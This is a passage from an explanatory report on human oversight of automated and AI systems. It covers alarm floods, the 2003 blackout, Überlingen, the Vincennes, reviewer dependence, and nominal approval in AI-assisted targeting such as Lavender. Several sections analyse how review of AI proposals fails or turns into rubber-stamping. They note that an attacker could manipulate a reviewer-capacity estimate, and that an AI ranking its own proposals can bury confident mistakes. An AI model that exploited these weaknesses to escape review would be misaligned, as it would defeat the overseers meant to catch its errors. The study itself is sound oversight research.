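| Alarms in ten minutes | EEMUA | ISA-18.2 |
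|---|---|---|
| Normal operation | Fewer than 1 is the goal, 2 is manageable, 5 is probably too many | 1 to 2 |
| After something has gone wrong | Fewer than 10 is manageable, more than 20 is hard to cope with | Fewer than 10 |

An "alarm flood" is more alarms than the operator can manage, for example more than ten in ten minutes, according to a definition reproduced by the Institution of Chemical Engineers (IChemE). The flood ends when the rate drops below five in ten minutes. Many plants have more alarms than the limits for normal operation allow. Chemical Processing cites a survey of 37 operator consoles that averaged 2.3 alarms per ten minutes, and a British government study that found five.

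The limits became standard practice before anyone had tested them properly. The Center for Operator Performance, a consortium of plant operators and automation suppliers, commissioned two experiments at Louisiana State University. In the first, described in Automation World's *Consortium Reports New Findings on Alarm Rates*, more than 30 students handled alarms on a simulated pipeline. They did about equally well at one, two, five and ten alarms per ten minutes. At 20 they were clearly slower, and they kept up with the urgent alarms by neglecting the others. Uhack (2010), in *Empirically evaluating and developing alarm rate standards*, calls the drop in performance between 10 and 20 alarms per ten minutes severe. A 2015 journal article with the same title recommends a maximum of one alarm per minute.

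In the second experiment, refinery operators and pipeline controllers worked for an hour at each of several higher alarm rates. They took an average of 19 seconds per alarm at 15 alarms per ten minutes and almost 26 seconds at 30, where a queue began to form. If they spent all of that time working, 30 alarms would need about 780 seconds, more than the 600 in ten minutes, which would explain the queue. The professionals were no faster than the students at ten alarms per ten minutes but about twice as fast at 20, so performance at low alarm rates doesn't show which operators can cope with high ones.

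Chemical Processing concludes that the limits are conservative and that experienced operators could probably handle more alarms. That is true of people who only answer alarms, as the participants did. Real operators also run the plant, so a lower limit may still be right. The article accepts that an alarm limit means little unless it specifies what other work the operator has to do.

The grid company has to set its limit on AI proposals in minutes of review, measured with its own dispatchers, and shouldn't apply these alarm limits. An operator needs about 20 seconds to deal with an alarm, so ten alarms in ten minutes take up a third of their time. Ten switching proposals at 90 seconds each would take 15 minutes.

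### The blackout of 2003

Too few alarms can be worse than too many. On 14 August 2003, a blackout cut power to 50 million people in the north-eastern United States and Canada, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Task Force Reports on Failures Behind Blackout*. One cause was that the alarms in the control room of FirstEnergy, an Ohio power company, had stopped working without anyone there noticing.

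*August 14th Blackout*, the official report by the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force, explains how this happened. The alarm program stalled while processing an event, and new data piled up behind it until the program's memory buffer overflowed. The main server failed at 14:41. A backup automatically took over the stalled program and failed 13 minutes later. Both servers paged the company's IT staff, who didn't tell the operators. The IT staff restarted the main server by 15:08, and their diagnostics indicated that everything was running again. The alarm program was still frozen, but nobody asked the operators whether they were receiving alarms.

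Between 15:05 and 15:41, three high-voltage lines touched overgrown trees and shut down, although none was carrying more than its emergency rating. Each loss forced more power onto the remaining lines. The operators had heard no alarms, so they believed all was well. A neighbouring company, a nuclear plant and the regional coordinator all phoned with information that suggested otherwise, but the operators didn't recognise what was happening. When the neighbouring company reported a brief fault on a shared line, an operator dismissed it as inaccurate or irrelevant.

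An operator first told the IT staff about the missing alarms at 15:42. By then a complete restart seemed too dangerous, because it would have left the operators with even less information while the grid was in trouble. In *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004), NERC, which set reliability rules for North American grids, says the operators took more than 90 minutes to suspect the alarm program. It considers them partly to blame, since they had received no new alarms after 14:14. An operator might well have found the long silence strange, but the IT staff had known for most of that time that the servers had failed.

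The regional coordinator's operators missed the broken connections even though their alarms were working. The alarms identified circuit breakers rather than lines, so an operator had to look up which line each breaker belonged to. At around 15:00, their analysis software also showed several hundred violations of safety limits. Another control room had no alarms that afternoon.

A silent failure is hard to catch by watching more closely, because a quiet screen looks the same whether or not the system is working. A better remedy is to send a harmless test event through the whole alarm chain every minute and have a separate device give an unmistakable warning if the event doesn't arrive. Checking that the program is running isn't enough, as FirstEnergy's IT staff discovered. The gun needs the same test, because the operator sees no red symbols both when the sky is empty and when the classifier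 has stopped working.

### Fewer alerts, more reviewers or a slower machine

**Reducing the number of alerts** is the first step, since many need no action. *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability* (Conklin, Gao and North, 2026) cites a survey by the security company Vectra AI in which computer security teams received an average of 4,484 alerts a day, failed to deal with 67% of them, and considered 83% to be false. In hospitals, between 85% and 99.4% of alarms are invalid. Staff learn to ignore such alarms and then respond more slowly to real ones.

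A filter can also remove alerts that matter. Suppose a filter halves the dispatcher's queue but hides 5% of the dangerous proposals, which then take effect without review. If the dispatcher used to catch half of the dangerous proposals, they must now catch at least 53% of the ones they see to stop as many as before. That seems achievable with twice as much time for each proposal, but the company would have to measure it.

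Sorting alarms is safer than removing them because every alarm stays on the list. Grouping alarms by priority clearly helped the students at 20 alarms per ten minutes. Most of the professionals also preferred the grouped display, but it helped them less, perhaps because only 5% of their alarms were high-priority. Sorting still depends on correct priorities. If the AI system ranks its own proposals with the least confident first, a confident mistake goes to the bottom of the list, where a busy dispatcher is least likely to look.

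**Adding reviewers** works well against a backlog. With 60 proposals an hour and one dispatcher, the queue keeps growing. If two dispatchers share the queue, each is busy 75% of the time, and a proposal waits about two minutes on average in the same simple queueing model. A third dispatcher cuts the average wait to about 14 seconds. The dispatchers review different proposals, so each has more time per proposal. This differs from having a second person check the same item, which did not reduce automation bias among the pilots in the last section.

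If the system makes only four proposals an hour in good weather, three dispatchers would each spend about 3% of their time reviewing them. The dispatchers would see very few errors and might stop looking for them. The company could give the extra dispatchers other work and call them in when a storm approaches, provided that they practise often enough to be useful.

**Pacing the machine** means limiting it to a fixed number of proposals an hour, or having it wait until the reviewer is ready before it makes another. A limit of 28 an hour would keep one dispatcher busy 70% of the time. Similarly, operators in Cummings and Mitchell's simulation could ask for more time to reach a target when they had too much to do. The simulation nearly always granted requests made 15 minutes ahead, but never those made at the last moment. Moving one deadline usually disrupted the drone's later ones too, so operators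 had to plan the delay before they were overloaded.

Pacing an AI system's proposals does little harm if the work can wait, as when the system recommends which pumps to service next month. During a storm, each delayed proposal may leave a power line overloaded. At the air base, the operator can slow the gun, but the drones will keep approaching in the meantime.

None of these measures helps much when errors are rare. Airport security services use software that inserts images of weapons into X-rays of real bags, so that screeners see targets more often. The grid company could similarly mix deliberately bad proposals in with the real ones and tell dispatchers afterwards which ones they missed. It could also use the results to track what share of bad proposals dispatchers catch. The test proposals must never reach the breakers, and they have to resemble the system's real mistakes, which the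 company may not fully know.

### Routing items by the operator's capacity

All these measures treat the reviewer's capacity as roughly constant. Conklin and colleagues propose estimating it continuously and using the estimate to decide what a person reviews. Their example is a submarine sailor who operates the combat system and also watches a cybersecurity display for nearly a thousand connected devices. An AI system investigates anomalies on this network and writes out its reasoning for the sailor to check.

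Other researchers have estimated workload from heart rate or brain activity. Conklin and colleagues use data that the submarine already records. They count the sailor's load as high if there is a torpedo in the water, if more than 15 other vessels are being tracked, or if the submarine has made at least three manoeuvres in the past hour. Deep water and training exercises indicate a low load. The software combines the estimate with the AI system's own assessment of how risky each item is, and picks one of four actions:

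- The AI system handles the item and logs it.
- The sailor checks the single riskiest step in the reasoning.
- The sailor checks all of the reasoning.
- Specialists on shore take over, if the submarine can communicate.

When the sailor has time, they see more items in full, which also maintains their skill. When they are busy, they see only the riskiest items, in shortened form.

The design addresses competing tasks, but it hides the most items from the sailor when the submarine is in the greatest danger. Conklin and colleagues reply that a high load should hold back only low-value items, and that the software should send the sailor more items whenever outside connections make an attack more likely. This works only if the AI system recognises which items have low value. If it mistakes a real intrusion for a printer fault, the sailor is least likely to notice the mistake during a busy hour.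 An attacker might also try to manipulate the capacity estimate. The proposal excludes the volume of non-cyber alerts partly for this reason, but its description of the estimate still includes alert volume.

Conklin and colleagues acknowledge that sailors could learn to approve whatever the software shows them. They require the software to keep every hidden item for a later audit and to send the sailor some items for review regardless of the estimate. Both precautions are sensible, though the compulsory reviews add work during the busiest hours.

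Nobody has shown that the method works. Conklin and colleagues report no performance results and describe the thresholds as candidates that need calibration. Their main claim, which they call a hypothesis, is that data about the submarine's surroundings can predict how much worse people become at reviewing. A fair test would compare the method with routing by risk alone and count the errors each lets through in busy and quiet hours.

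### When to restrict the system instead

Adding reviewers helps when there is enough time to review each alert but too many alerts for the current staff. It doesn't help when an alert's deadline is shorter than the review. If a power line will fail in 30 seconds and a proper review takes 90, more dispatchers could only help by splitting the checks, and agreeing on who checks what would probably use up the 30 seconds.

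At the air base, an operator who has time to review one drone may not have time to review several. Suppose ten drones arrive together, the operator needs eight seconds to identify each, and only 20 seconds remain after the gun has detected and aimed at them. One operator can identify two, so the base needs five operators, each with a separate camera feed. If only 100 drones come in a year, those five people will spend nearly all their time looking at birds rather than drones. The base would do better to close the airspace during an attack and let the gun fire unless an operator stops it, but only in the sector facing away from the airfield. Closing the airspace requires a fast and reliable way to warn aircraft already in the air.

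Adding reviewers doesn't help if they all consult the same database and it omits the repair crew. A rule that the system may switch only lines that are already live protects the crew however busy the control room is.

Restricting the system can also make overload worse. A dispatcher who needs five minutes to plan a switching sequence by hand can plan 12 an hour. If a storm calls for 60 an hour, turning the system off would leave most of them unplanned. The restriction therefore has to reduce the dispatcher's work. If 40 of the 60 proposals would only reduce the energy lost in the lines, the company can suspend those until the storm has passed. Reviewing the remaining 20 takes half of one dispatcher's time, which leaves enough to phone the crew.

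## Disagreement: between person and machine, and between people

A dispatcher who has time to phone the repair crew may learn that they are still working on a line that the AI system recommends switching on. That disagreement is easy to settle because the crew knows where it is working, but most are harder. An operator may disagree with a classifier's label for a grey shape, two operators may interpret the same camera picture differently, or radar and camera data may conflict. An organisation has to decide beforehand which judgement or reading prevails in each case and what the equipment does in the meantime. It should also have some reason to expect better results from these rules than from choosing at random.

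### How often an objecting operator is right

The illustrative operator from the comparison of the options catches half of the classifier's errors and overrides 5% of its correct labels. If 20 of every 1,000 "drone" labels belong to light aircraft, this operator overrides 59 labels, 10 for light aircraft and 49 for drones. The operator is therefore right in only 17% of the disagreements, while choosing between operator and classifier at random would be right in about half.

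The figure depends on how often the machine is wrong. With the same operator, it falls to 2% at a busy base where 0.2% of the labels are wrong, and rises to 67% at a base where one label in six is wrong.

An operator's objections can be worth heeding even if most of them are wrong. As before, they do more good than harm if firing at an aircraft is at least 4.9 times as bad as missing a drone. An objection raises the chance that the object is an aircraft from 2% to 17%, and an approval lowers it to about 1%. If there are ten seconds to spare, the crew should use them to get more evidence, such as by radioing the airfield, rather than to work out who has authority over whom.

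How readily people object also depends on what they have recently seen. In 2015, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey showed that people who had watched a forecasting algorithm make mistakes became less willing to rely on it, even if they had seen it do better than a human forecaster, an effect they called algorithm aversion. In later experiments, they found that people accepted an imperfect algorithm more readily if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly. The stakes in these experiments were small, but the effect could be harmful at an air base.

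Automation bias leads operators to accept a machine's labels too readily, but an operator who has approved nearly everything for months might doubt everything after one notorious accident. Suppose the operator then rejects 80% of the wrong labels and 20% of the correct ones. If 20 of 1,000 objects labeled as drones are really aircraft, the operator spares 16 aircraft and lets 196 drones through. The operator looks more careful than before, but the objections are worthwhile only if firing at an aircraft is more than 12 times as bad as missing a drone.

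### Überlingen, where two crews followed different rules

Airliners carry a traffic alert and collision avoidance system, or TCAS, which exchanges signals with nearby aircraft. If two aircraft are about to collide, their systems coordinate so that one crew gets an instruction to climb and the other to descend. On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev passenger jet and a Boeing 757 cargo plane were approaching each other at 36,000 feet near Überlingen in southern Germany. A single controller in Zurich was covering two workstations. Maintenance had disabled his visual collision warning and his main telephone line, and he noticed the collision risk late.

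FAA's *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200*, a case study by the American aviation regulator, gives the sequence:

| Seconds before the collision | Event |
|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS warns both crews of traffic |
| 43 | The controller tells the Tupolev's crew to descend |
| 36 | TCAS instructs the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend |
| 29 | The controller repeats his order to the Tupolev |
| 22 | TCAS instructs the Boeing to descend faster |
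| 13 | The Boeing's crew report their descent while the controller is busy with another flight |
| 8 | TCAS instructs the Tupolev to climb faster |

The Boeing's crew obeyed TCAS and the Tupolev's crew obeyed the controller, so both aircraft descended. All 71 people on board died.

The Tupolev's crew noticed the contradiction at once. "It says climb," the copilot said of TCAS. The instructor in command replied, "He is guiding us down," meaning the controller. According to BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), the official German inquiry, his decision to follow the controller was understandable from his point of view. He may not have known that TCAS normally gives the other aircraft the opposite instruction. One passage in the Tupolev's manual prohibited manoeuvring against a TCAS instruction, but another called air traffic control the basic system for avoiding collisions. The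 crew had learned about TCAS in a classroom but had never practised with it in a simulator.

The crews would probably have avoided the collision if both had followed the same rule, whether it put the controller first or TCAS first. The aircraft collided at 34,890 feet. The controller had given the Boeing no order, so if its crew had put him first, they would have stayed level, about 1,100 feet above the Tupolev. Putting TCAS first would also have prevented the collision if both crews had done it, according to a passage of the German report quoted in *Überlingen*, a blog post by the company MiGFlug.

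Still, there are good reasons to put TCAS first. It coordinates both aircraft, whereas the controller had spoken to only one crew and could not see TCAS's instructions to either. It also issues instructions only when ordinary separation has already failed. In October 2002 the BFU asked the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) to give TCAS priority over controllers. Japanese investigators had made similar recommendations a few weeks after the collision, because of a near-collision in January 2001. In that case a controller had confused two flight numbers and told a Boeing 747 to descend. Its crew kept descending, against their TCAS's instructions, towards a DC-10 that was descending as its own TCAS had instructed. The pilots saw each other in time to avoid a collision, but the 747's sudden dive seriously injured nine people. According to MiGFlug, ICAO changed its rule in November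 2003.

### What pilots did after the rule changed

In June 2011, two aircraft came within 50 feet vertically and 0.6 nautical miles horizontally of each other near Bern. One crew had started to follow TCAS and then switched to the controller's instructions, according to a summary of the Swiss inquiry that Squawk7777 (2013) posted on a pilots' forum. The rule that pilots must follow TCAS over a controller had been in force for more than seven years.

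Crews often do not follow TCAS instructions correctly. FlightGlobal reports a study by Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, of 1,184 TCAS instructions over 12 months. Eight seconds after the instruction, 38% of crews were following it correctly, nearly 24% were not following it, and 33% were doing the opposite. For instructions to climb or descend, correct compliance never exceeded 30%, however long the instruction lasted.

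These figures do not mean that pilots nearly crashed in two-thirds of the cases. Most of the instructions were to level off, typically when the aircraft was climbing fast towards an altitude where it was due to level off anyway, so a pilot may have seen no urgency. Eurocontrol found some cases in which a wrong response significantly reduced the separation between aircraft, but too few for firm statistical conclusions.

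How compliance is measured also matters. In *Pilot compliance to TCAS resolution advisories*, Pritchett and Fleming (2013) report that pilots complied for an average of 96.6% of an instruction's duration, but complied fully in only 68% of runs. A training programme helped, while changes to the traffic display made no significant difference. When the aircraft carried out the instruction automatically, more runs had full compliance, but compliance was much lower when the aircraft had to climb through the other aircraft's altitude. As a middle course, Airbus sells a function that uses the autopilot or the pilot's guidance display to help the crew fly the manoeuvre.

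Pilots often override TCAS, even though they are trained, the rule is clear and the danger is obvious. A base therefore cannot assume that crews will follow a written rule such as "the operator's objection prevails" or "the gun prevails". It has to practise these disagreements and compare recordings of the exercises with the rule.

### The Vincennes, where nobody noticed the disagreement

Everyone in the Tupolev's cockpit could hear that two authorities disagreed, but the crew of the American cruiser USS Vincennes contradicted the ship's computers without realising it.

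On 3 July 1988, the Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield used by both airlines and the Iranian air force. Seven minutes later the ship shot it down, killing all 290 people on board. The crew believed they were firing at an F-14 fighter descending towards them. The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, compared their accounts with the ship's data tapes. The tapes showed that the airliner had climbed steadily the whole time and was at almost 13,000 feet when the ship fired its first missile.

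The first mistake began when two of the ship's systems gave different identification codes for the departing airliner. The main combat system had recorded only a civilian code. An operator aimed a separate code reader at the airliner but left its range setting on the airfield for almost 90 seconds, and it picked up a military code, probably from an aircraft on the ground. Nobody reconciled the two readings, and the operator announced that the aircraft was an F-14.

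In the last 15 miles of the flight, a petty officer repeatedly reported that the aircraft was losing altitude, and by the end he was shouting. The officer who advised the captain on air threats had the correct altitude on his console but passed on the reports without checking. He explained that he had "reacted to people" he knew to be reliable. The large screens the captain was watching couldn't show altitude. Navy medical specialists suggested that the petty officer, convinced he was tracking an F-14, had unconsciously distorted the data to fit that belief.

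Some people read the evidence differently. An officer on the Vincennes jumped up and said "possible COMAIR" (commercial aircraft), and the captain raised a hand to acknowledge it. On the frigate USS Sides, about 18 miles away, the captain judged the same aircraft to be no threat, partly because it would not pass close to his ship and was not emitting a fighter's radar signals. The captain of the Vincennes did not include that judgement among the indications he recalled weighing.

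The senior officers who reviewed the case disagreed about how much the mistaken reports that the aircraft was descending mattered. General George Crist thought they may have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought they were unlikely to have been decisive, because an aircraft at 13,000 feet and nine miles away could still attack, and this one was approaching without answering warnings. Fogarty thought the captain "might not have engaged" if he had relied only on the combat system's data. But the system could not identify types of aircraft, so a rule to trust its data would have corrected the altitude error without establishing what type of aircraft was approaching.

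A rule of precedence doesn't help when nobody knows there is a disagreement. Software can look for one, for instance by raising an alert when a crew member reports a descent while the radar shows a climb. Crowe recommended examining a way to show "ascending" or "descending" on the large screens. He also wanted a senior officer to confirm any important report that changes the captain's understanding of the situation just as he is about to fire. Reports have to be checked at the time, because later memories are unreliable. Several of the crew remembered an altitude of about 7,800 feet, which the airliner passed through as it fell, 33 seconds after the missile hit.

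### What Petrov's decision proves

The best-known case of a person rightly overruling a machine is Stanislav Petrov's. On 26 September 1983, he was the duty officer in a Soviet bunker near Moscow when a new satellite warning system reported that the United States had launched one missile, then four more. He told his superiors that it was a false alarm. He later explained that a real first strike would have involved many more missiles, that ground radar showed nothing, and that he didn't trust the new system. Sunlight reflecting off high clouds had apparently triggered the alarm.

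Petrov's case shows that a person can catch a machine's error under extreme pressure, given evidence from outside the machine and enough knowledge to doubt it. But one success in one attempt is compatible, at 95% confidence, with any catch rate above 5%, so the case doesn't show how often people catch such errors.

The case is even less informative about false overrides. No American attack ever came, so nobody knows whether Petrov would have recognised one. An officer who dismissed every alarm without looking would have had the same perfect record throughout the Cold War. Petrov's reasoning about the number of missiles would also have misled him if the Americans had begun with five. People remember Petrov because he was right. Nobody cites the Tupolev's commander as an argument for human control, though he also overruled a machine for reasons that made sense to him.

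It is uncertain how much depended on Petrov alone. He could not launch anything himself, and his superiors might have waited for radar confirmation whatever he told them.

### Two reviewers with a veto

A base that doesn't want to depend on one person can add a second operator. It then has to decide what happens when they disagree. Suppose that each catches 50% of the errors and wrongly objects to 5% of the correct labels, and that they judge independently. If either may veto a shot, together they catch 75% of the errors but block 9.75% of the correct shots. If both must object, they catch only 25% and block just 0.25%. For 1,000 labels, 20 of them wrong, this gives:

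| Rule | Aircraft spared | Drones let through |
|---|---|---|
| One operator decides | 10 | 49 |
| Either of two may veto | 15 | 96 |
| Both must object | 5 | 2 |

The single operator is exactly halfway between the two joint rules. As a result, one of the joint rules always does at least as well, leaving aside staff and delay. If firing at an aircraft is less than about nine times as bad as missing a drone, the base should hold fire only when both object. Above that, it should let either of them stop the shot. (Below about half a drone per aircraft, it would do better without any operator.)

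Letting either operator veto a label also takes more work than requiring both to object. The second operator has to review the 941 labels that the first approved, instead of only the 59 that the first rejected.

American nuclear missile crews use a version of the either-may-veto rule. Two officers must turn their keys, so each can prevent a launch from their control centre. The rule makes sense when a wrongful launch would be far worse than a failed one. It would work badly for the grid system's routine proposals during a storm, because it would block almost one sound proposal in ten.

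### Reviewers who are not independent

All these figures assume that the second operator would reach the same verdict without the first. In practice, someone who sees that a colleague has already approved a shot is more likely to approve it too. Nuclear engineers have a standard way to allow for this in the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP), which Swain and Guttmann set out in a 1983 handbook. If a reviewer working alone misses an error with probability *N*, THERP raises that probability once another reviewer has missed it:

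| Dependence | Chance that the second reviewer also misses it | Both miss, if each alone misses 50% | Both miss, if each alone misses 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | *N* | 25% | 1% |
| Low | (1 + 19*N*) / 20 | 26% | 1.5% |
| Moderate | (1 + 6*N*) / 7 | 29% | 2.3% |
| High | (1 + *N*) / 2 | 38% | 5.5% |
| Complete | 1 | 50% | 10% |

The last column shows why dependence matters most for good reviewers. Under the chemical industry's convention, a dispatcher who responds to an alarm may be assumed to miss one problem in ten. A grid company might hope that adding a second dispatcher would reduce this to one in 100. But if the second has seen the first one's verdict and the dependence is high, the pair miss more than one in 20, so paying a second dispatcher cuts missed problems by less than half.

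Analysts judge the level of dependence from factors such as whether the reviewers belong to the same crew, work at the same time and use the same evidence. The formulas' results are not measurements, because the formulas themselves are conventions.

The experiments suggest that even assuming high dependence can be too optimistic. In the crew experiment mentioned earlier (Skitka, Mosier, Burdick and Rosenblatt, 2000), a second crew member did not reduce automation bias. Cymek reported in 2018 that people who believed a partner was also monitoring an automated system put less effort into checking it, and that pairs did no better than individuals. On THERP's scale that amounts to complete dependence, although it can arise without either partner copying the other, because both watch less carefully.

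Agreement among several people can therefore give false confidence. Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, describes a 2009 firefight in Afghanistan. His snipers reported enemy movement, his machine gunners confirmed it, and radio intercepts suggested that the enemy was closing in. He authorised his men to fire, but they fired at the wrong place, and two American soldiers were wounded. The gunners may well have been looking where the snipers had told them to, and an intercept can reveal an enemy's intentions without revealing his position. Ramos concludes that people should keep the decision to kill in close combat. He also thinks that an AI system that flagged contradictions might have changed the outcome, and his story supports this second point better than the first.

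The obvious remedy is to keep the reviewers apart until both have decided. This works better if they have different evidence. For example, one operator at the base could watch the camera while the other checks the aircraft's transponder signal and the airfield's list of departures. If a low, head-on aircraft looks like a drone to the first operator, the second may find that its pilot filed a flight plan.

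### When machines disagree

Machines have the same problem. If two classifiers give different labels, software can detect the disagreement but can't determine which label is wrong. With three, it can use the majority label. If each classifier mislabels 2% of objects and they fail independently, the majority label is wrong for only 0.12%. But if the supplier trained all three on the same pictures, they may all mistake the same aircraft for a drone, and voting won't correct the error. A camera combined with a radar that measures wingspan would be better than three cameras.

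TCAS avoids the problem because its designers built the units on both aircraft to coordinate before either instructs a crew. The counter-drone gun and the civil airfield's radar come from different suppliers and were not built to coordinate, so the base has to choose a default. Boeing adopted one after two 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019, when flight-control software acted on readings from a single faulty sensor. The revised software compares two sensors and stays off if they disagree. This default is sensible when the aircraft can fly safely without the function.

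### What happens while they argue

The Tupolev's crew had 36 seconds after the TCAS instruction to climb. Fogarty's team estimated that 20 to 30 seconds passed on the Vincennes between the first report of falling altitude and the decision to fire. Nobody can hold a proper discussion in that time, so the default determines the outcome of many disagreements.

The natural default for a weapon is to hold fire, because the crew can often still shoot later but cannot recall a shot. The advantage of waiting shrinks as the target approaches. A drone flying at 30 metres per second covers 300 metres during a ten-second argument, and after a few such arguments holding fire means letting it through. A base could hold fire after an objection until the object reaches a set distance, then follow whichever default is expected to do less harm under local conditions.

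The power grid may have no safe inaction. If the dispatcher rejects the system's proposal and has no other plan, the line stays overloaded, which can lead to a blackout. The right default depends on what the two disagree about:

- If the proposal would put voltage on a dead line, the line should stay dead until somebody has reached the repair crew. The cost is a longer outage for some customers.
- If the proposal would relieve an overload and the dispatcher doubts it, the company needs a third option that both can fall back on, such as disconnecting certain customers in an order agreed in advance. This does harm, but the amount is known and the company can reverse it.
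- If both plans are safe and differ only in energy losses, the dispatcher's should prevail, because an argument would cost more than the losses.

The third option is the most likely to be missing, because it requires planning when conditions are calm for a disagreement that may never occur.

### The price of objecting

Rules about who prevails have little effect if the person with the right answer keeps quiet. The Tupolev's copilot spoke up three times, twice to report the TCAS instruction and once to ask "Descend?" BFU judged that he wasn't assertive enough to make the commander reconsider, and that the commander's abrupt decision may have discouraged the others from speaking. The copilot also had no assigned duties on that flight, because the instructor had taken his usual place in the crew. Gaube and colleagues include explicit assignment in their definition of human oversight, and this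 case shows why it matters, since someone with no official role can see an error but lack the standing to stop it.

Airlines try to correct this with crew resource management, which teaches junior crew members to challenge decisions and senior ones to listen. Training the senior person was evidently not enough on the Tupolev, where only the two commanders had received this training and the instructor who overruled the copilot was qualified to teach it.

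Dissent can also damage a career. Petrov's superiors reprimanded him over his paperwork, and he received no reward at the time. After the Vincennes shootdown, General Crist issued a letter of censure to the officer who had passed on the unchecked reports. Crowe argued that the officer's errors were not culpable, and the Secretary of Defense had the letter withdrawn. Such leniency can be defended because people who fear punishment hide their mistakes. But it means that a crew member risks much more by delaying a shot the captain wants to take than by passing on a false alarm.

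The problem is worse at the air base, where the illustrative operator is wrong in five objections out of six even when the veto is worth having. If a commander judges operators by whether each objection was right, they will soon stop objecting. It would be fairer to judge them by their catch rate and false override rate over many trials, and to let anyone in the cabin stop a shot and give a reason afterwards. The words they use should also trigger a fixed action. If "possible civil aircraft" means that somebody must call the airfield before the gun can fire, the commander can't dismiss the objection by raising a hand.

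## Approval without judgment: AI-assisted targeting

An operator in the gun's cabin who never stops a shot may agree with a good classifier, or may have no real chance to disagree. In either case, the log contains a human approval for every shot. Telling the two cases apart is more pressing in a military headquarters, where officers approve targets from long lists that software helped compile.

### Four tests for nominal control

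Four things help to tell real control from nominal control, in which a person approves without the time, information or authority to decide otherwise:

- **Time per decision.** This is how long the approver spends on each item, compared with how long a proper check takes. Twenty seconds may be enough to spot a cockpit in a camera picture, but it is not enough to find out who lives in a house.
- **Independent evidence.** The approver needs evidence that the machine did not supply, and has to look at it.
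- **Rejection rate.** This is the share of the machine's outputs that the approver turns down.
- **Freedom to refuse.** The approver must be able to say no without a superior's permission and without suffering for it later.

The rejection rate is the easiest measure to collect, but it is also the easiest to misread, because it means little without a separate estimate of the error rate. In the symbols used to compare the options, an approver rejects a share *r* = *e·d* + (1 − *e*)·*f* of all outputs. Wrong rejections only add to *r*, so the catch rate *d* can't be higher than *r/e*. If an audit finds that 10% of the outputs are wrong and the approvers reject 2%, they catch at most a fifth of the errors, even if every rejection is correct. But if only one output in 1,000 is wrong, approvers who reject one in 1,000 may be making no mistakes. A high rejection rate doesn't prove judgment either,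 since an approver who rejects a tenth of the outputs at random catches, on average, only a tenth of the errors.

If approvers lacked the time or evidence to judge a recommendation, they almost certainly approved it without judgment. Having both is weaker evidence that they did use judgment, since the students in the NASA experiment had accurate gauges in front of them and still followed most of the wrong instructions. Whether approvers were free to refuse is hardest to establish, because people who expect trouble for objecting tend not to object, and so leave no record. The best single check is the one suggested for the grid company, which is to include some items known to be wrong and count how many the approvers accept.

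### The moral crumple zone

An organisation can still blame the person who gave approval, even if that person had only nominal control. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish named this problem after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. She argued that in a highly automated system, the nearest human operator can take the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent, which protects the technology's reputation.

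Two of Elish's cases are the Three Mile Island nuclear accident of 1979 and the loss of Air France Flight 447 in 2009. At Three Mile Island, a relief valve stuck open while a light on the control panel indicated only that the valve had received the command to close. On the Air France flight, ice blocked the airspeed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the startled crew stalled an aircraft that could still fly. Operators made mistakes in both accidents, but she argues that public accounts blamed them out of proportion to the control they had.

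Her argument is a reason to distinguish the two purposes of a human approver, preventing harm and providing accountability. An officer who approves 300 targets in a morning prevents little harm but seems to provide accountability, since the officer's name is on every form. However, the officer may be the wrong person to hold accountable, because the people who set the pace, chose what the officer would see, or decided that a glance was enough had more control over the result.

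If an organisation mainly wants someone to be responsible, a commander can answer for the whole target list and the procedure that produced it. This is more honest than having people pretend to have examined each entry. A captain who switches on a ship's close-in gun already accepts responsibility in this way. The organisation can't then list the approvals as a safeguard in its safety file, and it needs another way to catch errors.

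### Lavender

The best-known allegation of nominal human control in targeting concerns the Israeli army's operations in Gaza. In April 2024, +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’*, an investigation by the journalist Yuval Abraham, described a program that marked as many as 37,000 suspected members of the armed wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad as potential bombing targets. His sources were six Israeli intelligence officers who had worked with AI-generated targets during the war, according to Progressive Hub, which republished the article. They told him that the army relied almost completely on Lavender in the first weeks of the war.

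In the passage that Longreads (2024) reproduces, one officer said that those approving targets were often no more than a "rubber stamp". This officer normally spent about 20 seconds on a target before authorising a bombing, just to confirm that the target was male. The army did not require officers to examine the raw intelligence or find out why the program had chosen someone. According to Common Dreams, the same officer, identified only as B., also said that a person had to verify the target for "just a few seconds".

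The army disputes this account. According to an opinion column in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024), its position is that the output is only advisory and people make the key decisions. The army has also described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and denied that it is a list of people to attack. The two accounts conflict less than they appear to, because advice that an officer accepts in 20 seconds is still formally advice. They differ on how carefully officers examined that advice.

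The same column repeats a reported error rate of 10%. According to the investigation, the army got this figure by checking a sample of several hundred names by hand. It therefore had a measurement of *e*, which many safety files lack. But the army apparently relied on this result to let officers check less, and for that decision it also needed to know how many of the remaining errors they would catch.

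At an error rate of 10%, 100 names on a list of 1,000 are wrong. An officer who spent 20 seconds checking that each target is male could approve 180 names an hour but would catch very few of these errors. The check would remove any women among the 100, but it would pass a man who shares a fighter's name or has a fighter's old telephone.

If the sources are right, officers had too little time and evidence to judge the targets, and human control over these strikes was nominal. Nobody has published a rejection rate, and the sources said little about what happened to officers who refused. The sources are anonymous and described the early part of the war, and practice may have differed between units. The 20-second figure is one officer's estimate of how long they usually took.

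In December 2024 *The New York Times* reported that the Israeli military had used up much of its pre-war stock of vetted targets within days, and had then turned to AI on a vast scale to find new ones. That fits the sources' account of the pressure they were under, but it doesn't establish how long officers spent on each name, which only the army's own logs could do.

### The school in Minab

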